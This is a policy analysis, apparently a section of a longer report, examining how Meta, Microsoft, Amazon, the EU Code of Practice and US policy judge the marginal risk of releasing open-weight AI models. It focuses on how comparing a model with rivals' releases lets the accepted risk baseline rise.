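### Meta's "uniquely enable" test

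In February 2025, Meta adopted a test for its models. It was publishing the weights of its main models at the time, so the test applied directly to open release. The test's thresholds depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of a list of catastrophic scenarios. A model counted as critical only if the scenario would not occur without "this particular model".

Suppose an attack requires a capable model, and either of two models, A and B, would be enough.

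| Model under test | Other models available | Is the attack possible without the tested model? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | No | Uniquely enabling |
| B | A | Yes, with A | Not uniquely enabling |
| A, tested again | B | Yes, with B | Not uniquely enabling |

Publishing B reduces the number of uniquely enabling models from one to none, even though the attack is no harder and attackers now have a choice of tools. The verdict on B is defensible on its own because withholding B would not have prevented the attack. But it would be wrong to conclude from the last two rows that neither model is dangerous.

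A company that plans to release two models, A and B, on the same day could wrongly conclude that neither adds risk. Suppose the risk is 0 with neither model public and 100 with either or both. If the company counts B as already public when it judges A, then A adds 100 − 100 = 0. By the same reasoning B adds 0, but the two together add 100. The company can avoid this mistake by testing everything it plans to release as a whole, against what was public beforehand.

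The test is also all-or-nothing. If a model raises a terrorist group's chance of success from 2% to 20%, it is still not essential on a literal reading, because the attack could succeed without it. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applied the test, and Meta's staff may have read it less literally.

In deciding whether to release CWM, Meta compared it with three open models, including its own Llama 4 Maverick. Özcan and colleagues report that Meta had released the Llama 4 series without publishing an assessment against its own policy. Meta's case for releasing CWM therefore drew partly on a model for which outsiders had seen no such assessment. The conclusion did not depend on Maverick, because the other two models also matched or beat CWM.

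Meta weighed benefits as well as risks when it decided how to release models below the critical level. This approach could lead it to publish a model that a stricter company would withhold. Companies that compare themselves with competitors could then cite Meta's model as a reason to relax their own policies.

### Microsoft, Amazon and available tools

Under its February 2025 policy, Microsoft compares a new model with other tools, including "currently available open-weights models". The comparison helps Microsoft decide whether the model has a dangerous capability and how serious that capability is. Microsoft makes this comparison whether it intends to host the model or publish it, as it does with Phi.

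Under Microsoft's wording, a model's rating can depend on what rivals have published, unlike under OpenAI's biology threshold. A model that would have counted as dangerous in June 2026, because no public model was as good at building exploits, might receive a lower rating in September, with GLM-5.3 available. The safeguards that go with a high rating might then never be discussed. Microsoft also considers other factors, so the lower rating would not be automatic.

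Amazon asks whether a model gives material help with weapons or hacking beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search". This is close to a pre-AI baseline if "existing tools" means search engines and textbooks, but the baseline rises with each release if the term includes open-weight models. The example of internet search favours the narrower reading, but Amazon could make its meaning clear by dating the baseline, as OpenAI did.

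### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act leaves it unclear whether a company may assess its model relative to a competitor's. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, was published in July 2025 and gives more detail. It distinguishes safety measures, which limit the harm a model can do in use, from security measures, which protect the weights from theft or tampering.

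Williams and colleagues read the Code as letting companies compare a model with open models when deciding how well to secure it, for the same reason as Google DeepMind's clause. This helps companies that keep their weights private and want to spend less on guarding them. It has little bearing on whether to publish, since published weights no longer need guarding. More models will qualify for lighter security as open models improve. That is acceptable if open models match every dangerous ability, but a company that wrongly assumed a match would poorly protect the only model with that ability.

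Williams and colleagues find the Code less clear on safety measures. METR (2025) published a template for company policies, based mainly on the Code's safety and security chapter, with a section headed "Similarly safe or safer models". The heading suggests that a company has to compare the models' safety as well as their capability. If so, a company could rely on an earlier model only if that model's risks were acceptable, and a reckless release would not raise the level of risk allowed for later models.

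The Code also covers open models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones. Developers of these models must evaluate them, run adversarial tests and report serious incidents, according to Tse and colleagues. A company that significantly changes the capabilities or risk of someone else's model becomes responsible for it as its provider. This rule will not deter a criminal who makes such changes in private, but it could cover a business that turns a fairly harmless open model into a dangerous one, which a comparison made at the original release would miss.

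### American policy since 2024

In a 2024 report, the US telecommunications agency, NTIA, advised against restricting open weights for the time being because there was too little evidence about their marginal risk. It recommended that the government monitor the models, gather better evidence, and keep the option of restricting "certain future classes of model weights" if their risks came to outweigh their benefits.

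NTIA had not found that the marginal risk was zero. Its advice to monitor models was sensible for the models of 2024, but monitoring has an unavoidable weakness, because evidence that a model is dangerous may arrive after its weights are public. A restriction can then apply only to later models, which may add little to what people already have, so there is less reason to restrict them than there would have been to restrict the first.

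In January 2025, President Trump rescinded the order that had called for the report. By August 2026 his administration had a voluntary safety review for new models. Little is publicly known about the review, but MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, writes that it apparently excludes open-weight models. If the purpose is to catch dangerous models before release, open-weight models need the review most, because nobody can recall them if they turn out to be dangerous.

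According to the R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, a Commerce Department export-control order on 12 June 2026 took two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline worldwide for 18 days. The institute, a free-market think tank, argues that restricting a specific model does not stop a capability from spreading and that the interruption helped Chinese developers of cheaper open models.

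That argument applies the no-added-risk claim to government policy. It was weak in June, because GLM-5.2 was far behind even the earlier Mythos Preview at building exploits, so no comparable open model was available for that threat. It became stronger in August with GLM-5.3. The commercial harm the institute describes could have occurred in either month, since most customers want a good model for ordinary work and have no use for exploits.

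Other opponents of restrictions emphasise what the public would lose. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that American rules penalising open models would favour closed ones at home and give other countries the lead in open models. In a letter published by Microsoft (2026), supporters of open weights ask for benchmarks, adversarial testing and protections tied to demonstrated risk. A laboratory test can demonstrate a dangerous capability before release, but if only a real attack counts as a demonstration, the protections would come too late to recall the model.

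### Testing in proportion to a model's position

Tse and colleagues propose basing the amount of testing for an open model on how it compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them would need the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. One that equals them would go through standard tests, and one well below them would need only simplified tests and industry self-governance.

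Comparing open models with the best closed models saves effort on the many that pose no serious threat, but the standard rises as closed models improve. Suppose the best closed models score 55 on a hacking test this year and 85 next year. An open model that scores 50 would be close to them if released this year. An equally dangerous one released next year would be far below them and so get lighter treatment.

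The lighter treatment is reasonable if several open models have reached 50 by then. But the proposed tiers depend on the distance from closed models, whose safeguards limit what the public can do with them. If closed models have improved sharply and no open model has passed 30, the release that scores 50 gives attackers a much more capable model, and its developer might test it only lightly. Ranking each release against the best open model as well would identify this case.

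The framework has other provisions that could stop the baseline from rising. Developers should periodically review whether the cumulative growth in capability calls for a different threshold. The framework also sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. A yellow model might go only to approved researchers, or stay on a hosted service while testing continues. Developers should suspend the release of a red model, and the framework contains no exception for cases where an equally capable model is already public.

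That limit may not be firm. Under the proposal, developers would judge risk by combining the model's abilities, the people who might misuse it, the setting in which it will run and society's capacity to cope. Whether a model is acceptable could therefore depend on how well defended the society is. Allowing for better defences makes sense, but a developer that wants to publish its model could be optimistic about several of these estimates.

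*Beyond the Binary*, written in July 2025 and posted more widely in February 2026, offers a stricter rule. Özcan and colleagues would allow openness only in proportion to demonstrated safety, and expressly reject precedent as a reason to publish. If every developer followed this rule, they could not raise the baseline by imitating one another's releases, because each model's release would depend on its own demonstrated safety.

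Like any fixed ceiling, the rule would also forbid releasing a model that adds no risk because a comparable one is already public. Özcan and colleagues would leave most models fully open and soften the rule for risky ones with intermediate forms of access. Credentialed researchers could apply to download a risky model, much as they now apply for health data from UK Biobank. Others could experiment with it in a closed environment without obtaining the weights.

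They also suggest that supporters of openness could help people adopt existing open models instead of releasing ever more powerful ones. If a public model is already a full substitute for a new one, releasing the new one may add little benefit as well as little risk. A developer that defends its release as harmless because it duplicates an existing model therefore has to explain what the public gains. It may have a good answer, such as lower running costs or better support for a neglected language, but those improvements could also make the model more useful to some misusers.

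The rule still lacks a standard for how much safety a developer must demonstrate. Özcan and colleagues propose that government AI safety institutes develop the thresholds and test methods, but acknowledge that the institutes have different priorities.

*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, RAND, 2026) focuses on whether developers test for the risks specific to open weights. It reviews 37 families of open models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the paper's criteria for a proportional evaluation, and most met none.

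Better tests could slow the rise of the baseline by reducing the errors that let a more dangerous model pass as comparable, but they cannot stop it unless somebody also sets a limit. The finding also casts doubt on comparisons that developers have already made. A company that calls its model no riskier than an earlier one usually cannot look up how dangerous the earlier one becomes after malicious fine-tuning, because nobody has published a suitable test of it. The company can download the earlier model and test it, but Casper and colleagues point out that such tests take a lot of computing, which makes them hard to run across thousands of models.

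Developers can reduce the burden of testing without tying the standard to what their rivals do. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, a 2026 paper on European law, recommends weighing what a test would reveal against the burden of running it. It suggests starting with cheap methods, such as multiple-choice questions, when a poor result would be enough to rule out a serious danger. For example, a model that cannot answer basic questions about pathogens does not need an expensive laboratory study, whatever other companies have released.

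A poor result is reassuring only if the test worked, which it did not in the Japanese institute's first run of GLM-5.3.
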